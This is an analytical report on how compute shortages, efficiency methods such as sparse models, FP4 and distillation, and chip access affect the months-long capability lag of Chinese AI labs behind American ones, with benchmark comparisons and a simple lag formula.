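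*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also treats AI researchers as copies of a model sharing a fixed stock of compute. It notes that experiments could be a further bottleneck but does not model it. The research group Forethought considers this bottleneck one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could keep accelerating its own development without more hardware (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025). A companion analysis, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, adds that training each new generation could take months, but finds workarounds for both problems plausible. Such workarounds, if they exist, would also help labs with weak chips.

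For now, AI mostly helps human researchers instead of replacing them. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has raised the productivity of AI research by about 9% since coding agents appeared. A lab whose AI tools are seven points better, or about half a year ahead, would then be 1.8 times as productive. The effect seems to be growing. In surveys, technical workers estimate that AI makes them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview.

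A lab doesn't have to run these tools on its own chips. Lambert found that most AI developers in China build software with Claude, although Anthropic nominally bars its use there. Liang wants DeepSeek to use its next model to speed up its own research before offering the model to anyone else. But American labs can use their strongest models internally before releasing them, if they release them at all. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, said in January that these unreleased models may be widening the gap between China and the United States.

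## Which methods make up for weaker chips, and by how much?

Training on the outputs of stronger models can probably make up for a several-fold shortage of compute, but no known method makes up for a tenfold one. Efficient model designs save even more compute, but labs with the best chips use them too, so the designs make larger runs practical on weak chips without closing the gap with those labs.

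### Who gains from a saving?

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) judges such methods by whether they help labs with little compute more than labs with a lot. If a new method halves the compute everyone needs, a tenfold gap remains tenfold. Many Chinese labs face a gap of about this size. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

An efficiency gain that every lab shares still helps a lab with a fixed target. It can shorten a training run from several years to a few months, even if rivals use the same gain to train larger models.

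### Sparse models

Kimi K3 selects 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so each token uses only 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters. If every token used all of them, training on the assumed 35 trillion tokens would take 27 times as much compute (5.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 2.2 × 10²⁵). On 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, training would then take 3.3 years instead of 45 days.

The factor of 27 overstates the benefit, because a dense model with 2.8 trillion parameters would also be better than K3. A fairer comparison is between models of equal quality. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group trained a sparse model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them used per token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model performed slightly better with less than a seventh of the compute.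 If K3's saving were also sevenfold, an equally good dense model would take about ten months to train on the Ascend cluster.

K3 probably saves more than that. From over 300 training runs, Tian and colleagues found that the advantage grows as a model gets sparser. It also grows with training compute, so the labs with the most compute gain the most. Google researchers published the modern form of the design in 2017, so labs with plenty of chips have been able to use it since then too.

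Sparse models also run less efficiently, because the chips have to send tokens between experts. Huawei reported utilization of over 50% for its dense Pangu model and 30% for its sparse one. At those rates, a sevenfold saving in arithmetic shortens the training run only about fourfold.

DeepSeek reduces this loss by dividing the experts into small groups, so that the chips compute with one group while sending tokens to the next. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), this made inference 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast in tests on Nvidia and Ascend chips. DeepSeek calculates that V4-Pro's transfers add no delay as long as a chip performs at most 6,144 FLOP for each byte its link can carry. The Ascend 950, with 1 PFLOP/s in FP8 and a link of about 1 terabyte per second, performs about 1,000 FLOP per byte. A GB300 performs over 5,000, which is close to the limit. Sparse models therefore suit slow chips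 with fast links, at least when the experts are on neighbouring chips.

### Fewer bits per number

Nvidia has shown that four bits per number can be enough for most of a training run. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), its researchers trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in the four-bit format FP4. The model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% when trained in the eight-bit format FP8, but it did slightly worse at programming. To keep the run stable, the researchers left 16% of the main layers in a 16-bit format, spread out extreme values before rounding, and rounded some numbers up or down at random so that the errors would average out.

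The time saved is much smaller than chip specifications suggest. FP4 arithmetic is rated at four times the speed of 16-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's GB200 and six times on the GB300. *Quartet II* (2026) measured whole training steps for models with 3.3 to 11 billion parameters and found that they ran only 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast with FP4 as with 16-bit arithmetic, because part of the work still uses longer formats. The gain rose with model size, but *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) cautions that results from medium-sized models may not hold for larger production runs.

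FP4 would also widen the hardware gap. A GB300 triples its speed when it moves from FP8 to FP4, while an Ascend 950 only doubles it on paper, so Nvidia's lead would grow from about five to one to about 7.5 to one. Huawei is working on its own format, HiFloat4. Taghian, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs*, tested it on models with up to 30 billion parameters and came within about 1% of the prediction error of a full-precision run. They had to simulate the format and measured no speeds, because they knew of no Ascend chip that could run it. (They said the same of MXFP4, a common industry format, although Huawei's specifications for the 950 list an FP4 speed.)

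For now, a lab that uses Ascend chips gains more from moving to FP8 on the Ascend 950. But Nvidia's customers have had FP8 since the H100, so the move only removes a disadvantage.

Storing numbers in fewer bits speeds up text generation even if the arithmetic is no faster, because the chip has less to read from memory. DeepSeek stores V4's experts in FP4 when the model generates answers for reinforcement learning. Moonshot does something similar with K3, and says in its launch post that the reason is compatibility with a broad range of hardware (Kimi, 2026).

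### Sparse attention

In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. DeepSeek-V4 reduces this work in two ways. About half its layers merge every four tokens into one entry and then read only the most relevant entries, 1,024 of them in V4-Pro. The other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and read all the entries. Both kinds of layer also read the latest 128 tokens unmerged.

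In a text of a million tokens, a layer of the first kind reads about 1,000 of 250,000 entries, and a layer of the second kind reads about 8,000. For each new token, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic of DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, and 10% of the memory for earlier text, although it has more active parameters. DeepSeek used sparse attention for most of V4's pre-training but gives no figure for the saving there. The benefit is largest for very long texts, such as the answers in reinforcement learning.

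DeepSeek's next model, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, also reduces the arithmetic needed to process a prompt. Most prompt tokens skip much of the second half of the network, so the model uses 8 billion parameters to process a prompt token and 16 billion to generate an output token.

These designs let small clusters train strong models. V4-Pro activates 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which took about 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek's reported 16,000 Ascends would need 62 days for that training at the speeds assumed for the 49-day run. V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters, would take 16 days. In DeepSeek's own tests, the V4-Flash base model beat the V3.2 base model on most benchmarks with about a third of the active parameters.

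### Do labs with few chips find better methods?

Labs that are short of chips have a strong reason to find ways to use them more efficiently. Epoch AI says a risky idea costs less to try in a small run than in a huge one, so leading labs may prefer proven methods. DeepSeek has invented several methods that other labs now use, including GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs fewer computing resources.

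However, leading labs have more compute for experiments and pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for purchasing power. The Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. Epoch AI therefore expects labs with little compute to innovate more slowly, if anything.

*Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Moonshot's new model turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, which came out a year earlier. Emberson and Edelman estimated that efficiency across the whole field improved threefold a year. Moonshot was therefore roughly keeping pace with the field, which doesn't make up for having less compute.

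### Dividing the work between chips

A lab with several kinds of chips can give each the work it does best. Nvidia's H20 has more memory bandwidth than its H800 but does arithmetic more slowly. *AReaL-Hex* (2025) compared the two in reinforcement learning. For the same money, the H20 generated 2.72 times as much text as the H800, while the H800 did 3.12 times as much training as the H20. If generating text made up 70% of the cost on H800s, moving that part to H20s would cut the total cost by 44%.

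By the same reasoning, a lab with both Nvidia and Ascend chips should pre-train on the Nvidia chips. It should use the Ascends to serve users and generate answers for reinforcement learning, because they lag least in generating text.

Generation can also use a mix of chip brands, because each group of chips works on its own answers. The system in *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) generated answers on three kinds of accelerators, in separate clusters if necessary, and did all its training on H800s. A chip failure also does less damage during generation. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it affects one unfinished answer, whereas a failure during training can interrupt a whole step.

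DeepSeek records every token as the model writes it, so an interrupted answer can continue where it stopped. Restarting from scratch would bias the model toward short answers, because they are more likely to finish before an interruption.

A drawback of mixed hardware is that the chips may round numbers differently. If the chips used for generation use a shorter number format than the training chips, the two copies of the model behave slightly differently, and the lab has to correct for this in training.

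More labs may soon be able to split their work this way. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models on Ascend chips, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026).

Labs with only the best chips gain less from dividing the work, because their chips are good at everything. Dividing the work helps with pre-training only if it frees Nvidia chips from other work. A lab with hardly any Nvidia chips still has to pre-train on weaker chips, as DeepSeek reportedly plans to do with V5.

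### Designing chips and models together

DeepSeek is working closely with Huawei on the design of future chips, according to two people quoted in The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*. In its V4 report, DeepSeek asks chipmakers in general for enough power to run arithmetic, memory and links at full load together, and for faster signals between chips. It sees little point in making links faster once they can complete transfers while the chips are computing. It also proposes replacing a common activation function in the model with one that needs no exponentials or divisions, because these hold up the main calculation.

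HiFloat4 is another example of joint design. It groups numbers in blocks of 64 because an Ascend processing unit multiplies 64 pairs at a time. Nvidia's FP4 format uses blocks of 16, so 64 numbers would take four blocks, each with its own scale.

Fitting models and software to existing chips has produced useful but modest measured gains. Huawei, for example, increased speed by 60% with Pangu Ultra MoE. Any benefit from DeepSeek's advice on chip design will come slowly, because new chips take years to develop. Leading labs can design chips for their models too, as Google has done for about a decade.

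### Copying

Labs learn from one another through published papers, rivals' former employees and the knowledge that something is possible. In 2021, academics published RoseTTAFold in response to DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 2, within seven months of that model's release. They had few details about AlphaFold 2, and their model scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for DeepMind's. After OpenAI showed that reasoning models worked, several other labs had their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as much.

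Epoch AI points out that a lab would need another training run of about three months to use a rival's new method, even if it understood the method on the day of release, and that the rival would keep improving in the meantime. On weaker chips, the run takes longer or has to be smaller. Post-training methods are an exception because a lab can apply them to a model it already has, as DeepSeek did with R1.

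Copying also goes in both directions. DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, an optimizer that other researchers had developed, and borrowed a change to attention that OpenAI had used. Nvidia based the FP8 run in its FP4 study partly on DeepSeek's method. Researchers also move in both directions, though most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

Epoch AI doubts that any of this could offset a tenfold gap. It cites an economic study in which a firm's market value rose by only 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%. Copying mainly lets a lab run fewer experiments, because it can skip approaches that others have ruled out. But MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments and other research than on final training runs, so they evidently can't copy everything they need.

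### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In the strict sense, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, but labs at other companies usually see only the teacher's finished text. Leading labs distil their own large models into smaller ones, but they have no stronger teacher for their best model, so distillation helps followers most.

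DeepSeek demonstrated the method by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples from R1:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

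The examples contain about 4 billion tokens. One pass through them with the 32-billion-parameter model takes 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the standard formula, or about two hours on 1,000 Ascend 950DTs. This estimate excludes Qwen's pre-training, which Alibaba had already paid for.

How much compute distillation saves depends on the test. Epoch AI finds that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA Diamond, but by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. Evidence from broader sets of tests is thinner. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of the methods used. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet people preferred the larger model in only 56% of direct comparisons. From this, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute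 needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

Buying distillation data is cheap compared with training. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude. MiniMax's alleged exchanges with Claude may have yielded 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for the Qwen models. At K3's output price of $15 per million tokens, that many tokens would cost $1.5 million, or about 1% of what MiniMax spent on research compute in a year.

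The method has limits:

- Small students can't absorb everything. The 1.5-billion model scores only 34% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing gives 25%.
- Distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks and worse elsewhere. OpenAI's mini models, for example, are often weak at recalling facts.
- Leading labs can keep their strongest models to themselves or sell them only to selected customers.
- To reason well in many settings, a model has to learn from its own trial and error, so the lab still needs large-scale reinforcement learning.

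### Getting better chips

A lab can also buy the advanced chips that both governments permit, rent them abroad or smuggle them. The known deliveries are small, at about 10,000 H200s for each of several large Chinese internet companies. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the five leading American developers each used the equivalent of between 615,000 and 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so if one lab received all of the roughly 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, it would have about as much compute as SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, had a year earlier, at the end of 2025. This report has no comparable figures for smuggling or renting, which Epoch AI names as ways for Chinese labs to get more compute without estimating their scale. The American rule of November 2026 is meant to restrict remote use.

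Even small deliveries of H200s matter to a lab that otherwise depends on Ascends. Under the assumptions of the earlier examples, 10,000 H200s would pre-train a model as fast as 27,000 Ascend 950DTs.

### The combined effect

| Remedy | Effect on the final run | Effect on experiments | Do leading labs gain as much? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse models | At least 7 times less compute than a dense model | Similar saving | Yes |
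| FP4 training | 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as 16-bit in tests | Similar saving | More |
| Sparse attention | Some saving, not measured | Large saving with long texts | Yes |
| Dividing the work | None, unless it frees better chips | More compute available | No |
| Joint design | Up to about 60% faster with software changes | Fewer designs fit the chip | Yes |
| Copying | None directly | Fewer failed experiments | Roughly |
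| Distillation | Several times less compute for the same level | Less work on training data | No, for their best models |
| Better chips | An H200 replaces about 2.7 Ascend 950DTs | Similar saving | They already have them |

Multiplying all these savings would greatly exaggerate how far a lab can catch up, because its rivals share most of them. If distillation cuts the compute a lab needs to a third, a tenfold gap in compute shrinks to about threefold. Distillation and copying also require another lab to have gone first, so they help a lab follow the leaders but not overtake them.

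A lab that wants to lead has to test untried ideas, and shortening the final run frees little compute for that. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 12% of Z.ai's spending on research compute. Halving their cost would free 6% of that budget, while avoiding a quarter of the other work would free 22%. A lab can therefore restore the most iteration speed by designing experiments that use less compute, moving generation to its weaker chips and getting any better chips it can.

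## How many months behind does a hardware disadvantage leave a lab?

The best Chinese models of 2026 were about two to eight months behind the best American ones at release, depending on the test. By a simple formula, a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute would be eight to eleven months behind, or four to six if it can learn enough from the leaders' models. These estimates roughly match the measured lag, but chips can't be its only cause, because some American companies with plenty of chips also trail by months.

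### Counting back to an equal score

Researchers usually measure a capability lag by taking a model's score and checking how long ago the leading lab first reached it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does this for open-weight models, which anyone can download and which include nearly all the leading Chinese models. He uses the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. He counts the days from the release of the first public proprietary model with an equal or higher score to the release of the open model's weights.

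By this measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. Moonshot had offered K3.1 Pro on its own servers since 23 October, and counting from that date, the lag is 52 days.

A model's lag grows by a day every day until a better one replaces it. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September, and Claude Fable 5.2 now led with 368.

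Epoch AI includes this waiting time by calculating the lag for each day of a period and taking the average. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were four months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This treats an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag is six months. The same data also support an estimate of about seven months, because the average gap was 8 points and the frontier takes about that long to gain 8 points at its recent pace.

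Epoch AI also compared Chinese and American models directly, with data from 2023 to about the end of 2025. The Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the lag ranged from four to 14 months. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

### Tests the developers didn't choose

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, found a longer lag. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier when the model came out in April. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, the model appeared to be only two months behind.

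CAISI treats models like students and benchmark tasks like exam questions. It gives each model a capability and each task a difficulty, and chooses the values that best fit all the results under this formula:

**probability of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))**

CAISI compares V4 Pro's capability with that of earlier American models. On CAISI's rescaled capability scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times V4 Pro's.

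Much of the difference from DeepSeek's results comes from tests that developers can't see in advance. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming tasks, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models translate programs into another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

CAISI found a similar pattern with GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which were at most two months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

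*How far behind are open models?* finds that, across 17 benchmarks, open models lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models work harder to raise their scores on public benchmarks, so public tests probably understate the lag by a few months.

### Other errors, in both directions

Public scores also leave out models that labs have not released. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Anthropic's employees had Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The first comparable model for the general public, Claude Fable 5, came out in June. If the February model was already as good as the June one, an index of public models missed three and a half months of Anthropic's lead. Longer safety testing at American labs also hides some of their lead, and scaling01 guesses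 that this amounts to about a month.

Some errors make the gap look too large. For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, so they could do more than the versions most customers get. An outside evaluator that doesn't know the best settings for a model will also underrate it. Scores on mathematics problems, for example, were 5–10% higher with Z.ai's own instructions than without them.

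A gap in percent is even harder to interpret, because the best models already score close to the maximum on many benchmarks. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 solved 98.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 solved all of them. But on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%.

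The lag also differs by field. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 in tests of front-end coding, which means building the visible part of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind in hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

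The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind on offensive cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says this gap has broadly held. K3.1 Pro, from October, matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June.

| Measured by | Comparison | Lag in months |
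|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026, on the ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026, on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
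| Raschka | Kimi K3, July 2026, on the Progress Index | 3.1 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026, on the Progress Index | 2.1 |
| AISI | Open models in offensive cyber tasks, July 2026 | 4 to 7 |

The three lag estimates for K3 range from just over one month to more than five, although two of them come from indexes by the same company. The Intelligence Index gives a lot of weight to short coding and agent tasks, where K3 is strong. Together, these results seem to best support a lag of four to eight months in general ability, with shorter lags in the fields Chinese labs concentrate on.

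### From a compute gap to a lag

A forecaster can also work out the lag from the hardware. Suppose a lab always has a tenth of the leader's training compute. It can then do today what the leader could do when the leader had a tenth of its present compute. How long ago that was depends on how fast the leader's compute grows:

**lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ growth rate**

If frontier compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a tenfold gap gives a lag of ln 10 ÷ ln 4.5 = 2.30 ÷ 1.50 = 1.53 years, or about 18 months. If copying and distillation cut the compute the follower needs to a third, the gap shrinks to 3.3-fold and the lag to just under ten months.

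This calculation leaves out improvements in algorithms. Eighteen months ago, the leader had a tenth of its current compute and older algorithms than the follower uses today, so its models were weaker than the follower's are now. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the growth rate rises to ln 4.5 + ln 3, or 2.60, and the lags fall to about 11 and 5.5 months.

Epoch AI's newer rates, fivefold for compute and sixfold for methods, shorten the lags a little further.

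| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from better methods | Lag with a tenfold gap | Lag with a 3.3-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | Not counted | 18 months | 9.6 months |
| 5-fold | Not counted | 17 months | 9.0 months |
| 4.5-fold | 3-fold | 10.6 months | 5.6 months |
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 10.2 months | 5.3 months |
| 5-fold | 6-fold | 8.1 months | 4.2 months |

The lower rows assume that the follower learns every new method as soon as the leader does. If it learns them *d* years late, and *c* and *a* are the growth rates of compute and methods, the formula becomes:

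**lag in years = (ln(compute ratio) + a × d) ÷ (c + a)**

If compute grows fivefold and methods improve threefold each year, a six-month delay in adopting new methods raises the lag from 10.2 months to 12.6 for a tenfold gap, and from 5.3 months to 7.8 for a 3.3-fold gap.

Because the formula uses a logarithm, large changes in hardware have a modest effect on the lag. With fivefold annual growth in compute and threefold annual progress in methods, each doubling of the compute gap adds about three months. Even a 25-fold gap, like the one between Huawei's and Nvidia's total output in 2026, would put a lab about 14 months behind.

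### Does the formula fit the observed lag?

Solving the formula for the compute gap shows how large a gap would explain an observed lag. At the growth rates in the last two rows of the table, a four-month lag corresponds to a 2.5- to 3-fold gap, and an eight-month lag to a 6- to 10-fold gap. The observed lags are therefore consistent with a tenfold gap that distillation reduces severalfold. If methods improve quickly, they are also consistent with a tenfold gap that distillation hardly reduces.

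Kimi K3.1 Pro fits this pattern less well. Its 64-day lag corresponds to a compute gap of less than twofold, but Moonshot is generally thought to have less than half as much compute as Anthropic. Either Moonshot's methods are unusually good, or the public index overstates its model's capabilities, or both.

The formula also assumes that both labs train for the same length of time, but a lab with weaker chips can accept a longer run instead of a smaller one. For a model of K3's size, 50,000 Ascend 950DTs need only 44 days more than 50,000 GB300s, so this lab would be about a month and a half behind, rather than the eight to ten months that the formula gives for a ninefold gap. This works only while the run is short, because if the leader already trains for as long as is worthwhile, the follower can't catch up by training longer.

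Most importantly, we can learn little about Huawei's chips from the observed lags. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to save their Nvidia chips for their main training runs, so their lags mostly reflect having too few good chips. Meituan's LongCat 2.5 is a more direct test because it was trained entirely on Chinese hardware, and Meituan's own scores would put it three to five months behind. But DeepSeek's self-reported lag was six months shorter than CAISI's estimate, so an independent test of LongCat 2.5 could well show a much longer lag.

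### What happens if compute grows more slowly?

Slower growth in compute would delay new capabilities for everyone. Suppose a capability needs 100 times today's effective compute. If compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold a year, the leader reaches it in 20 months. If compute only doubled each year, it would take 31 months.

The delay would be longer if progress in methods also slowed, which is plausible because developing them takes experiments. If that progress slowed in the same proportion as compute growth, the capability would arrive after 47 months, more than two years late.

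| Frontier compute growth | Progress in methods | Time to 100 times today's effective compute | Lag of a lab with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 20 months | 10 months |
| 2-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 31 months | 15 months |
| 2-fold a year | Slows in proportion, to 1.6-fold a year | 47 months | 24 months |

In the last row, the follower's lag more than doubles, although it still has a tenth of the leader's compute. Its models would be no further behind the leader's in ability, because the leader also improves more slowly. A lag in months is therefore a poor guide to the gap in ability when the pace of progress changes.

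Export controls would have a different effect if they slowed only the follower. If its compute grew threefold a year while the leader's grew fivefold, each year the compute gap would widen by two thirds and the lag would grow by a little over two months.

scaling01 has published a forecast of this kind based on ECI trends. It looks forward, asking when Chinese models will reach the level the leader has now. The estimate for Mythos Preview's score of about 161 is March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced that model, with a range of about nine to 14 months. The lag looking backward from K3 was only about six months on the same trend lines. The forward figure is longer because the Chinese trend line is less steep, and because Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its date.

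K3.1 Pro may already have beaten this forecast. It matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index, and Fable 5.1 scores 164 on the ECI.

### What besides chips keeps a lab behind?

A shortage of chips holds a lab back, but having plenty of them isn't enough to put it at the frontier. Amazon is one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December 2026, according to Raschka. That is almost three times K3.1 Pro's lag at release. Google also has far more compute than Moonshot, but Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in October, two points less than K3.1 Pro.

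Talent and money matter too, since American labs can offer higher pay and buy better training tasks. Labs with more money can also buy more chips, so it is hard to separate the effect of a small budget from the effect of export controls.

Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull clearly ahead in one area, possibly by training models directly on user feedback. Developers get less of this feedback when customers download the model and run it themselves. The article also argues that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability.

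Release policy can change the measured lag even when labs' capabilities stay the same. China seems to catch up when American companies hold back their best models, and seems to fall behind when Chinese companies go a few months without releasing a flagship. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes how, after K3 in July, Chinese labs released only smaller, cheaper models until October.

That quiet period started a debate about distillation, because Anthropic, OpenAI and US agencies were trying to stop it at the time. Some commentators concluded that Chinese labs couldn't advance without copying from American models. 佘 sees K3.1 Pro as a counterexample, since it improved on K3 despite the new defences. Neither argument is strong, because three months between flagship models is normal and Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro on outputs collected earlier. If the defences work, the effect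 should be clearer in 2027's models.

### Is the gap closing?

Kimi K3 convinced several observers that Chinese labs were closing the gap with American ones. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute called his report "China has caught up in frontier AI" and argued that K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag. Open models have also gained on closed ones over a longer period. In a comparison by SemiAnalysis, Meta's open model Llama 2 scored 40 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76. In December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 scored 94 on a newer set of tests, and GPT-4o, then seven months old, scored 95.5.

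scaling01 calculates that if the trends on the Intelligence Index continued, Moonshot would overtake Anthropic in February 2027 and Chinese models would lead American ones by late 2027. But scaling01 doesn't trust this projection, and on the ECI the trend lines never cross.

The gap measured just after a single release can be misleading. The best open model was 12 points behind on the Intelligence Index before K3.1 Pro and 3 points behind after it. New American models then came out, and by 4 December the gap was back to 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

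Others expect China to catch up in hardware because of the export controls. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. He has an obvious interest in selling to China, but DeepSeek's work on Huawei's software fits his argument. If DeepSeek switches mainly to Huawei's system by 2028, as Shan and Patel expect, it will depend less on Nvidia but won't necessarily be closer to the frontier.

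Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the gap may be widening. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years. It guesses, with low confidence, that the compute and capability gaps have both stayed about the same so far. But American companies are building data centers that cost tens of billions of dollars each and will hold millions of chips, and Chinese companies can't buy or make enough chips to keep up. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations has argued that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the United States should keep its controls.

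The case for a lasting gap in chips rests on manufacturing. Huawei's supplier SMIC fits about half as many transistors on a square millimetre as Taiwan's TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI expects that ratio to persist until 2030 because SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Huawei plans to increase density by stacking layers of circuits, a method it calls LogicFolding, but the first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030. Nvidia plans to stack circuits in its Feynman chips in 2028, which would raise its density advantage from about twofold to almost fourfold.

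| Forecast | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot overtakes Anthropic on the Intelligence Index | February 2027, if trends hold | scaling01 |
| A Chinese model reaches Mythos Preview's ECI score | March 2027 | scaling01 |
| Chinese models lead on the Intelligence Index | Late 2027, if trends hold | scaling01 |
| DeepSeek relies mainly on Huawei's system | By 2028, possibly 2027 | Shan and Patel |
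| Huawei's computing output is about 1% of Nvidia's with Chinese memory alone, or 11% with heavy smuggling | 2028 | Epoch AI |
| The capability gap has not narrowed much | 2028 to 2029 | Epoch AI |

Most of these forecasts are compatible because they predict different things. Chinese models could lead an index of everyday tasks while Huawei makes only a small fraction as many chips as Nvidia. The forecasts do disagree about general ability, where Epoch AI's is better supported because private tests and the ECI show no sign that China is about to catch up.

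The lag is also unlikely to grow dramatically in the next two years. At current growth rates, the compute gap would have to quadruple to add six months to the lag. That could happen to a lab that lost all access to Nvidia chips, but Chinese labs still have their existing chips and some ways of getting more.
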